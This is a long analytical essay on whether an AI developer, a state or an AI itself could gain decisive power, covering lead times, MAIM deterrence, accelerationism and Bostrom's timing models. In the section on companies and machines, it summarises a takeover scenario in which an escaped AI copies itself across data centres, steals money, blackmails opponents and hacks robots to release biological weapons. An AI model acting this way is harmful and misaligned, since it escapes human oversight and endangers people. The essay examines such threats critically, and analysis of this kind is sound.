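A project with a lead of months might be able to stop its rivals and set up a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, but it would also have to be willing to do so. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it neither conquered the world nor stopped the Soviet Union from building its own. An AI might not hesitate in the same way, depending on its goals.

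### What a three-month lead is worth

Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the ECI, reports that the best models have gained about 15 points a year on the index since April 2024. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead over its nearest rival is about 4 points ahead.

Now suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough to make its research ten times as fast, and the runner-up's AI does the same three months later. By then the leader has gained 37.5 points, and it stays that far ahead for as long as both continue at the new pace. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, only about 33 points apart, so the three-month lead would represent more progress than the whole industry made in those three years.

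This assumes that nobody else benefits from the faster methods until they discover them independently. The table also includes a case in which the methods leak after one month, and another in which everyone speeds up at once, perhaps because the leader sells its AI to anyone.

| What happens | Leader's margin | Same margin in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stays steady | 3.75 points | 3 |
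| Leader alone speeds up for three months | 37.5 points | 30 |
| The faster methods leak after one month | 15 points | 12 |
| Everyone speeds up at once | 3.75 points | 3 |

In the last case the runner-up is also ten times as fast, so it can cover the leader's margin in about nine days. Acceleration can therefore make a small lead very large or almost eliminate it, depending on how quickly the acceleration spreads to rivals.

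Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, responds in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) to the objection that AI will grow continuously across many projects, that trade and theft will spread it, and that coalitions will form against any front-runner. He argues that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could still be enough for a decisive advantage if AI makes technological progress 10 to 100 times as fast, partly because the leader can hoard its innovations. The argument fails if leaks also become ten times as fast. Kokotajlo labelled the post an argument by analogy to historical cases.

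Nobody has yet reported acceleration on this scale. METR found a roughly twofold acceleration inside Anthropic. At that pace, a three-month lead would equal about six months of progress at the old rate.

### The United States and China

The best-known argument that superintelligence would give a state supremacy comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of an OpenAI safety team. According to a course page from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that billions of automated scientists and engineers will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that whoever has them will dominate those who do not.

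Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

A lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage if progress became ten times as fast, since it would then be worth 20 or 30 years. At that speed a three-month lead would be worth only two and a half years, and progress would have to become about a hundred times as fast for it to match the coalition's advantage. Aschenbrenner says that "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, but for a different reason. In those months a developer might go from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level,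 and the superhuman system might be able to shut down enemy forces by hacking before anyone had deployed it widely.

The Gulf War is an imperfect comparison. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained its soldiers, whereas a laboratory 20 years ahead has only designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close this gap, with economic growth of tens of percent a year, but someone would first have to build the factories. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed rival, he suggests that better sensors could find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and mass-produced interceptors could stop the rest. This plan would have to work against nearly every warhead on the first attempt, without a rehearsal against the real target.

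Aschenbrenner doesn't take an American lead for granted. China builds power plants much faster than the United States, it can make usable AI chips, and he says that weak security at American companies makes it trivial to steal their algorithms. He wants a lead of about two years, because with only two months neither side could risk slowing down for safety. But if theft is that easy, a lead of any length could vanish quickly, so his argument depends on the much tighter security he calls for. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later personal blog post reviewing his predictions, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Looser export controls and new commercial deals, for example, went against the security response he expected.

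### Why rivals might not wait

A government that believed Aschenbrenner would have a strong reason to act before its rival built superintelligence. This incentive is the starting point for the deterrence theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, which a state with a strategic monopoly could also overcome. They accept that sole possession of superintelligence might bring a strategic monopoly, but doubt that other powers would let anyone achieve one.

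The first state to build a superintelligence could dictate terms to everyone else if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would have reason to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. Rivals would start with spying, then turn to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the centre. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

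This standoff is less secure than it sounds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can disable them. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show that the software inside has started to improve itself. If progress became ten times as fast, rivals would have much less time to notice, decide and act. Once a finished model had been copied to many sites, destroying one of them would achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections and agreed rules about escalation, which would help more with detecting self-improvement than with the shorter time to respond or the spread of copies.

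The theory gives reason to doubt that a state would gain supremacy, but it also implies that the forecast of supremacy is dangerous even if false. Governments decide whether to attack based on what they fear, so a widespread belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage could lead to war even if nobody was about to build a superintelligence.

### Companies and the machines themselves

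A company would find it harder than a state to gain supremacy. If it keeps its best model to itself, it protects its lead but gives up sales that would pay for chips and electricity. If it sells access, its customers become more capable too, and competitors can study what the model does. Either way it needs suppliers, and it has no army to stop a government from taking it over. A company could still become very powerful if a government came to depend on it, or if its AI was so good at hacking that officials were afraid to intervene.

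An AI system could copy itself, so it would not need to win over a workforce. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace and runs as 10,000 copies. If the copies never duplicated each other's work, they would do the work of a million human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of such a process if they ran it at full speed. A race between states could then end with the AIs in control rather than any state.

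They also sketch how a single escaped system might take over. It would copy itself to scattered data centres, steal money online as North Korea does, blackmail its opponents, hack humanoid robots and use them to release biological weapons. The sketch includes no estimate of how likely each step is. Humanoid robots were still rudimentary when the paper appeared, and the AI would need most of an industrial economy to keep its data centres running afterwards.

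People could also lose control gradually. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that refused, armies would face the same pressure, and eventually nobody could switch the systems off without wrecking the economy. This could happen without any project gaining a decisive lead, and the first superintelligence would have no special role in it.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that greater intelligence brings control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They replace the single concept of intelligence with capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do, and power is roughly its ability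 to change the world around it. A system can become much more capable without becoming more powerful, because people choose which bank accounts, machines and decisions to entrust to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect large economic effects to take decades. The productivity gains from electric motors took nearly 40 years to appear because factory owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices. AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed over two decades because errors on real roads can kill people. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40 percent of American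 adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The argument doesn't depend on that last figure, which is now more than two years old.

In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they pay little attention to recursive self-improvement because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better algorithm doesn't shorten a clinical trial or make a legislature more likely to change a law.

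The AI researcher François Chollet has long raised the broader objection that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon stop becoming more intelligent. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes him as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision". That remark describes only current systems, but his argument about surroundings would apply to any system.

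Narayanan and Kapoor similarly attribute human ability mainly to tools, so they expect better AI to make the people who use it more capable too. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections. They quote a reply from the blogger Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, who argues that humans evolved on the savannah, where nothing rewarded accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a forecaster's skill comes from data and training, and that much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Both sides could be right about different tasks. More intelligence adds little power where luck or missing information sets the limit, but there may be far more room to exceed human ability in designing weapons or breaking into computers.

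The argument from slow adoption is also much weaker when applied to attacks. A hospital has to choose to buy a diagnostic tool and learn to use it, but software can break into the hospital's network without being adopted by anyone there. Slow institutions even help attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave known flaws unrepaired for years or decades, because the systems have to run without interruption or their makers have gone out of business. An AI that found such flaws faster than people could repair them would gain power without anyone's consent.

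The argument about surroundings has a similar weakness. If human ability comes largely from tools and accumulated knowledge, an AI with network access can use many of the same tools and much of the same knowledge. It can also hire people to do what it can't. A human expert takes decades to train, whereas a developer can make as many copies of a trained system as it has the chips to run, and each copy starts with everything the original knew. These advantages reduce an AI's dependence on its surroundings but don't remove it, because physical experiments would still take time and some knowledge exists only in the habits of particular organisations.

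It is therefore easier to see how an AI, or its owner, could quickly do great damage than how either could rule. Shutting down a country's power grid might take a few hours of hacking, but governing the country afterwards would require police, supplies and people who obey, or enough machines to replace them, and those are subject to the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own account also has a gap. They expect people to stay in charge, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people turned to brain work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what would be left for them if machines took over brain work too. People who can't understand what the AI they supervise is doing may have formal authority over it but little real control. Narayanan and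 Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, so their view is partly a recommendation, and it will hold only as long as competing companies and governments keep those limits in place.

### How long leads have lasted

So far, no developer has kept a lead for long. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest ECI score through June 2026. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed 17 times, including that one. Since then, the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for the contrast: GPT-4 was an outlier at its release, and competition has become much fiercer since.

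The count exaggerates the turnover somewhat. Epoch treats any increase in the score as a change of lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error. It also counts models rather than companies, so a company can overtake itself. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and o1 replaced it that December, so OpenAI led for 194 consecutive days, still far short of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants.

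Followers have also stayed close. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, up from three months in an earlier study. They counted an open model as having caught up if it was not significantly worse than its closed predecessor. If it has to score strictly higher, Epoch AI puts the lag at six months. The longer figure fits better with the average gap of 8 points, which is about six months of progress at 15 points a year. Epoch AI also found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

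These figures are good evidence against a lasting lead under present conditions. Several companies can buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and learn from what the others release. If one of them had a method that kept the others from ever catching up, the rankings should look very different by now.

They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and companies sometimes hold back their best ones, so a growing private lead might not show up. The record also comes from a period in which no developer's AI made its research close to ten times as fast. In the worked example, the runner-up is three months behind both before and after the acceleration, so a count of weeks at the top could look normal while the capability gap grew tenfold. To detect that, researchers would have to compare the developers' unreleased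 models and find out whether a competitor speeds up at about the same time as the leader or only after the leader has pulled far ahead.

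## The argument that AI should be built as fast as possible

Accelerationists want more advanced AI as soon as possible, and they think that governments, ethicists and safety researchers do harm by slowing it down. Their case doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because someone who expects only better medicines and cheaper goods can also want them soon. It rests on the premises that technology drives human progress, that delay causes deaths, and that restraint gives power to the wrong people. The most radical accelerationists also claim that the laws of physics support their position.

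### Effective accelerationism and thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism began in 2022 with a few pseudonymous accounts on Twitter. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the name is a jab at effective altruism, and the movement attracted technologists outside AI because it pushed back against public worries about their whole industry.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from dissipative adaptation, a theory of the physicist Jeremy England. According to this theory, matter driven by an outside source of energy can settle into structures that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord argue that living things are such structures and that intelligence helps them find more energy. People then form companies and states, which compete for resources, and capitalism directs resources to the ones that are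 useful to civilisation. They therefore regard capitalism as a form of intelligence. They want to follow the "will of the universe" towards ever larger civilisations that capture ever more energy, and they call the limit of this process the technocapital singularity. In December 2023 Forbes identified "Beff Jezos" as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

They base their case against regulation on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. They argue that regulators, who work with crude models of a chaotic economy, reduce its variety and so slow society's adaptation. A free market, in their view, tries many things at once and keeps what works.

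In this argument, the beneficiaries of AI need not be human. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord disclaim any allegiance to biological life and expect intelligence to move into other materials in order to reach the stars. They argue that readers need not fear a future of unconscious machines because conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage, but they offer no evidence for this.

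England's theory supports much less than they need, according to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong. The theory builds on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

probability of a process / probability of its exact reverse = e^Δ*S*

Here Δ*S* is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings, in suitable units. Billiard balls that roll to a stop warm the table slightly. The reverse, in which the table cools and the balls start moving, is possible but so unlikely that nobody will ever see it. England extends the relation to compare two states a system might end up in. Other things being equal, the state reached with more dissipation is more likely. But the odds also depend on how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the change could reverse, and how much dissipation varies between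 the possible routes.

These other factors can easily decide the outcome. Suppose a force field seals off a tree and its soil, letting only radiation through. Sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on leaves or on bare ground, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage, and eventually it dies and rots. Mercury absorbs roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth does, and nothing lives there. The theory also applies only to systems driven from outside, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe drives it.

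Even if the universe does tend towards growth, it doesn't follow that people should promote growth. That conclusion needs a further premise, that people should promote whatever the universe tends towards, which can't be derived from physics. A large share of infants used to die of natural causes, and people were right to fight this with medicine. A reader of the original post made the same objection by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat cancer because the patient's body will return its nutrients to the ecosystem. The appeal to physics is also self-defeating, because nobody would need a movement to promote growth if it were as inescapable as gravity. If people can slow growth down, they still have to decide whether they should.

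A more defensible version holds that societies that reject a powerful technology may lose out to those that adopt it, so anyone who wants their society to last should adopt it too. This practical advice doesn't depend on a cosmic will. But it appeals to people's interest in their society's survival, and Jezos and bayeslord are content for machines to be the survivors.

Their argument from variety is stronger than their argument from physics. Economists have long argued that planners lack the scattered knowledge that markets put to use. But this is a reason to try many different experiments more than a reason to move fast, and a handful of companies now train the leading models in similar ways on similar chips. Trial and error also works only when people can recover from the errors. Fitness, in Fisher's sense, means success at reproducing. Its nearest equivalent in a market is growth, which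 a company can achieve while harming people who never bought anything from it.

### Andreessen and Altman

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more conventional case in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He imagines an endlessly patient tutor for every child and an AI collaborator for every scientist, and calls AI perhaps the best thing civilisation has ever created (quoted in Shin, 2023). He rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse or help criminals. AI won't decide to kill people, he argues, because it is mathematics and code and has no motives, unlike animals that evolved to fight for survival. This isn't enough to rule out the danger, since a chess program isn't alive either but reliably finds moves that defeat its opponent. He argues more convincingly that the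 fear of permanent mass unemployment usually assumes a fixed amount of work to share out, whereas past automation created new kinds of work.

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed that October. In it Andreessen says that technology can solve any material problem, names the precautionary principle as an enemy, and describes holding back AI that would have prevented deaths as a form of murder. He lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the movement's patron saints.

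Andreessen has a financial interest in AI. Time reports, citing The Information, that his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. Jezos, quoted in Mother Jones, calls giving to charity a waste and recommends investing in start-ups instead. *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, describes both effective accelerationism and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. These interests are a good reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show where the arguments go wrong.

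Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes a gentler case for speed. In "The Intelligence Age" (2024) he writes that everyone's life can become better than anyone's is now, and that superintelligence may be only "a few thousand days" away. He warns that if people build too few chips and power plants, AI will be a scarce resource that countries fight over and mostly rich people enjoy. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) he writes that the takeoff has already started but feels manageable because people quickly get used to each advance. He also proposes solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people want over the long term, before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This is a substantial concession, because it would mean waiting if alignment took longer than building the systems.

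### Technology and progress

Economists broadly agree with Andreessen that lasting growth in income per person depends on new technology. But a new technology often needs a great deal of support before people benefit widely from it. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred in 1977, after an intensive ten-year international campaign. Eradication required governments, health workers and money as well as the vaccine.

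A good average record also doesn't show that every technology should arrive as fast as possible. Andreessen's favourite example of excessive caution is nuclear power, and he may well be right that countries should have built more reactors. But the same physics produced nuclear weapons, and hardly anybody wishes more countries had acquired them sooner. The history of technology is a reason for optimism about AI in general, but it can't settle how fast companies should build a system that might kill the people who make it.

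### What delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote both the best-known argument for putting safety before speed and the most careful argument for hurrying. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he considers someone who gives possible future people the same weight as living ones. For that person, each year of delay in settling other star systems loses a vast number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of it, whereas extinction loses everything. Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, arriving a year earlier gains about a billionth of the future, so an added extinction risk of one in a billion would cancel the gain.

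The result changes if only people who already exist count. Present people may die before advanced technology can save them, so this view favours speed, as *Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, explains. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns the point into a series of models. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

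(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Society can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's solution implies that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

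(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
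| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

When safety research is slow, launching early makes more sense in the model because waiting reduces the risk so little. In the middle row, where research removes a tenth of the risk every year, the best choice in the model is to launch a system that has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If people value each future year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the 97 percent limit drops to about 44 percent. The model also overstates how many people would die early in a delay. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 percent. With the lower rate in the formula and a 10 percent yearly reduction in risk, waiting another year remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6 percent.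 The gap between the two death rates would shrink over a long delay, because the people alive today would be older and more likely to die.

An average can also hide a terrible outcome. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If 97 people in 100 died and the other three lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, slightly better than 40 years for everyone, but almost nobody would accept that trade. Bostrom's later models allow for people who value the first extra decades of life more than later ones, which makes the models' recommendations more cautious. He also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from hurrying, so a policy that gives them priority should favor faster development.

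The paper leaves out future generations, so extinction is no worse in its models than the deaths of everyone now alive. Anyone who gives even modest weight to later generations should want a longer wait. Bostrom acknowledges that other considerations matter and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop a system capable of AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have such a system, because they can then test it directly. A developer can pause alone only if it is far enough ahead of its competitors, and current leads are short.

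### Who gains from restraint

Andreessen thinks the greatest risk is that China will come to dominate AI first. Altman made a similar argument in the Washington Post in July 2024, presenting a choice between AI that democracies lead and AI that authoritarian governments control. Andreessen also fears that large companies will use safety rules to shut out smaller competitors. He would let big companies and start-ups build as fast as they can, and let open-source AI spread freely.

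Some of these worries are well founded. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move underground or to less cooperative states, an exemption for national security might shift it to the military, and some parties to an international agreement might cheat. Compliance costs also burden small firms more, although lawmakers can apply the strictest requirements only to the largest developers.

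But these objections apply most strongly when one side slows down alone. If two governments suspend large training runs together, and inspectors confirm that the data centres are idle, neither falls behind the other. Some restraints hold back a rival more than the country that imposes them, which is the purpose of export controls on advanced chips. Moving faster also doesn't widen a country's lead if rivals can copy its advances. Andreessen's own programme would make copying easier because it supports open models, which a Chinese company can download as easily as an American start-up can.

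### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto in "My techno-optimism" (2023). He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, speeding up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include better air filtering and faster vaccine development against pandemics, software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws, and tools that help the public spot false claims.

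This is partly an answer to the fear that the wrong people will gain power. When attack is easy, people need a strong authority to protect them, and whoever runs it can abuse that power. Small communities can look after themselves if defence is easy, much as Switzerland's mountains helped it stay independent. Better defences also help whichever country or company builds the most powerful AI first, so nobody has to decide beforehand who deserves to win.

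Many technologies are hard to sort in this way. An air filter can't infect anyone, but an AI that finds flaws in software helps attackers exploit them as well as owners repair them. The advantage goes to whoever uses it first, and repairs are often slow. Defences against ordinary hackers and diseases might also fail against a superintelligence that invents new methods of attack. In January 2025, Buterin went further, proposing legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Chips would need regular authorisation to keep running. Someone can therefore share much of Andreessen's optimism and still want a way to slow AI down in an emergency.

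### How executives and investors argue

Even Buterin's remedies are mostly technologies. The researcher Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examines how far the people who direct the AI industry look to technology for answers. He defines the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine as excessive trust that technology is the superior way to solve complex social problems, and he builds it from four ideas of earlier critics:

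- **Tech goggles:** framing social problems as technical ones, such as reducing fairness to a number.
- **Solutionism:** expecting a single fix for a problem with many causes.
- **Techno-chauvinism:** believing that technology is objective and always better than the alternatives.
- **Cult of technology:** having an almost religious confidence in what technology will do.

Treating social problems as technical ones reinforces faith in technology. For example, someone who sees poor schooling as a technical problem looks for a technical fix, such as AI tutors, and prefers it to hiring teachers. They then take any apparent success as a reason to put more faith in technology.

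Pérez-Urbina identified 19 powerful people: 11 chief executives, three chief technology officers and five managing partners of investment firms. From 32 eligible texts he chose 14, published between 2017 and 2025, with two each by Altman, Andreessen, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He labelled sentences that express or contradict the doctrine, and also labelled how the writers respond to concerns about AI. He then counted the labels per 1,000 words and gave each a weight of 1 or 2. The weighted totals, PRO and ANTI, yield two scores:

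adherence = PRO − ANTI

balance = min(PRO, ANTI) / (PRO + ANTI)

Positive adherence means that a text leans towards the doctrine. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress, with weight 2, and four that put efficiency first, with weight 1. That is three and two sentences per 1,000 words, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. The text's responses to concerns also reinforce the doctrine, which adds 2 and brings PRO to 10. If ANTI is 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5/15, or 0.33.

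The typical text leans moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors differ widely. Both of Andreessen's texts are extremely one-sided, and Altman's "The Intelligence Age" also scores very high. Amodei's 2023 speech on Anthropic's safety policy leans strongly the other way. Ten of the 14 texts combine a vision of a utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13, the author acknowledges a risk and then moves on to managing or justifying it in a way that favours technology. Andreessen acknowledges no concerns in his manifesto. Pérez-Urbina also finds a milder "benign techno-optimism" in Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and Suleyman's "Containment for AI". Both authors expect great things from AI but deny that progress is automatic, and they call for laws and institutions to steer it.

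He reports that the texts became more polarised and generally more favourable to the doctrine after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Five of the seven authors adhered more closely to the doctrine in their second text than in their first, and four of those five also became less balanced. He suggests commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against the safety warnings of 2023 as causes.

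The evidence for this change is weak. Only two of the seven authors, Khosla and Pichai, have one text from before the launch and one from after it. Pérez-Urbina notes that four of the five texts with the most cult-of-technology language came after the launch. But so did ten of all 14 texts, so chance alone would put three or four of them in the top five. He also warns that the occasion matters. Amodei gave his speech at a summit on AI safety, where anyone would talk about risk.

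The sample is small and mostly American, and it includes nothing by Elon Musk or by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had published no eligible texts. Pérez-Urbina also chose the weights himself and labelled each sentence by his judgement. If sentences about technology as the driver of progress had a weight of 1 in his example, adherence would fall from 5 to 2. He presents the scores as rough guides for closer reading.

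Some of the labels also presuppose a conclusion. Proposing a technical remedy for a risk counts towards the doctrine with the maximum weight, even when that kind of remedy is right, so Buterin's air filters would raise his score. Refuting a concern also counts towards it, even if the refutation is correct.

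## How the forecast attracts money and shapes policy

Many of the executives in Pérez-Urbina's study write as though nobody could stop the progress of AI. This is a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and is the main cause of social change. Critics of the industry argue instead that AI advances quickly because people who expect superintelligence fund it, and that those people could spend their money on something else.

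### How a forecast can pay for itself

In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan describes how a forecast can bring about what it predicts. When companies announce that AGI is near, investors fund them and researchers join them for the money and prestige. With more chips and staff, the companies build better models. Journalists, who often rely on the companies for information, report each improvement as a step towards AGI, so the forecast looks more credible and attracts more money. Rival companies and governments join in for fear of coming second. Meanwhile, other kinds of AI research lose people and funding.

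O'Sullivan thinks the usual forecast dates help attract money. Forecasters tend to place AGI five to 20 years away, which is near enough to justify heavy spending now but too distant for anyone to hold them to account. Researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-20th century.

Money has so far bought progress in AI, and only very rich companies could have paid for the rapid growth in training compute. A model that writes better code is evidence about what the next model will do, but only weak evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Still, an outside organisation, METR, found the acceleration at Anthropic, so not every report of progress is publicity. The point about dates is also weaker than it was, because some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is soon enough to show whether they are wrong.

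### Transformationalists and skeptics

The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over AI's future is mostly about history and philosophy, and only partly about computers. They call people who expect AI to transform society transformationalists, and people who doubt it skeptics. Both camps contain people who are more and less cautious about what anyone can know:

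- **Strong transformationalists**, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, regard the transformation as inevitable.
- **Weak transformationalists**, such as Bostrom, regard it as likely.
- **Weak skeptics** also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, thinks that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential.
- **Strong skeptics**, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

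Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions. Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell? How far ahead can anyone forecast technology? Will innovations come faster than the bottlenecks that hold them back? They think science can't prove an answer to any of these, so each camp relies on assumptions about how history works.

Forecasts of continued acceleration and of leveling off have both failed. The historian Henry Adams based a general law of acceleration on the doubling of coal output, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. Use in the United States has since passed 90 percent.

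In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on expert surveys, an apparent alternative to such curves. But people who take AGI seriously are more likely to answer a survey about it. According to Fisher and Severini, about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. A forecast can therefore spread without new observations, because believers answer the survey and its results persuade other people.

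Fisher and Severini also point to an argument in Vinge's 1993 essay that later summaries tend to omit. Besides accelerating technology and an intelligence explosion, Vinge relied on competition, arguing that the first to build superintelligent machines would gain so much that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe that it is.

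But they set the burden of proof for transformationalists too high. They say that anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially, but progress could slow down and still reach AGI. A government that gives AGI a 10 percent chance within ten years also has reason to prepare for it, even if it has no faith in technology. The question about innovations and bottlenecks can be partly answered by measurement, and estimates of the ratio λ/β are a rough attempt to do so for AI software.

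### Moore's law as a forecast and a target

Fisher and Severini describe Moore's law as the template for Vinge's and Kurzweil's larger forecasts. It is also the best example of a technological forecast that was partly self-fulfilling. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled about every year and forecast that this would continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years.

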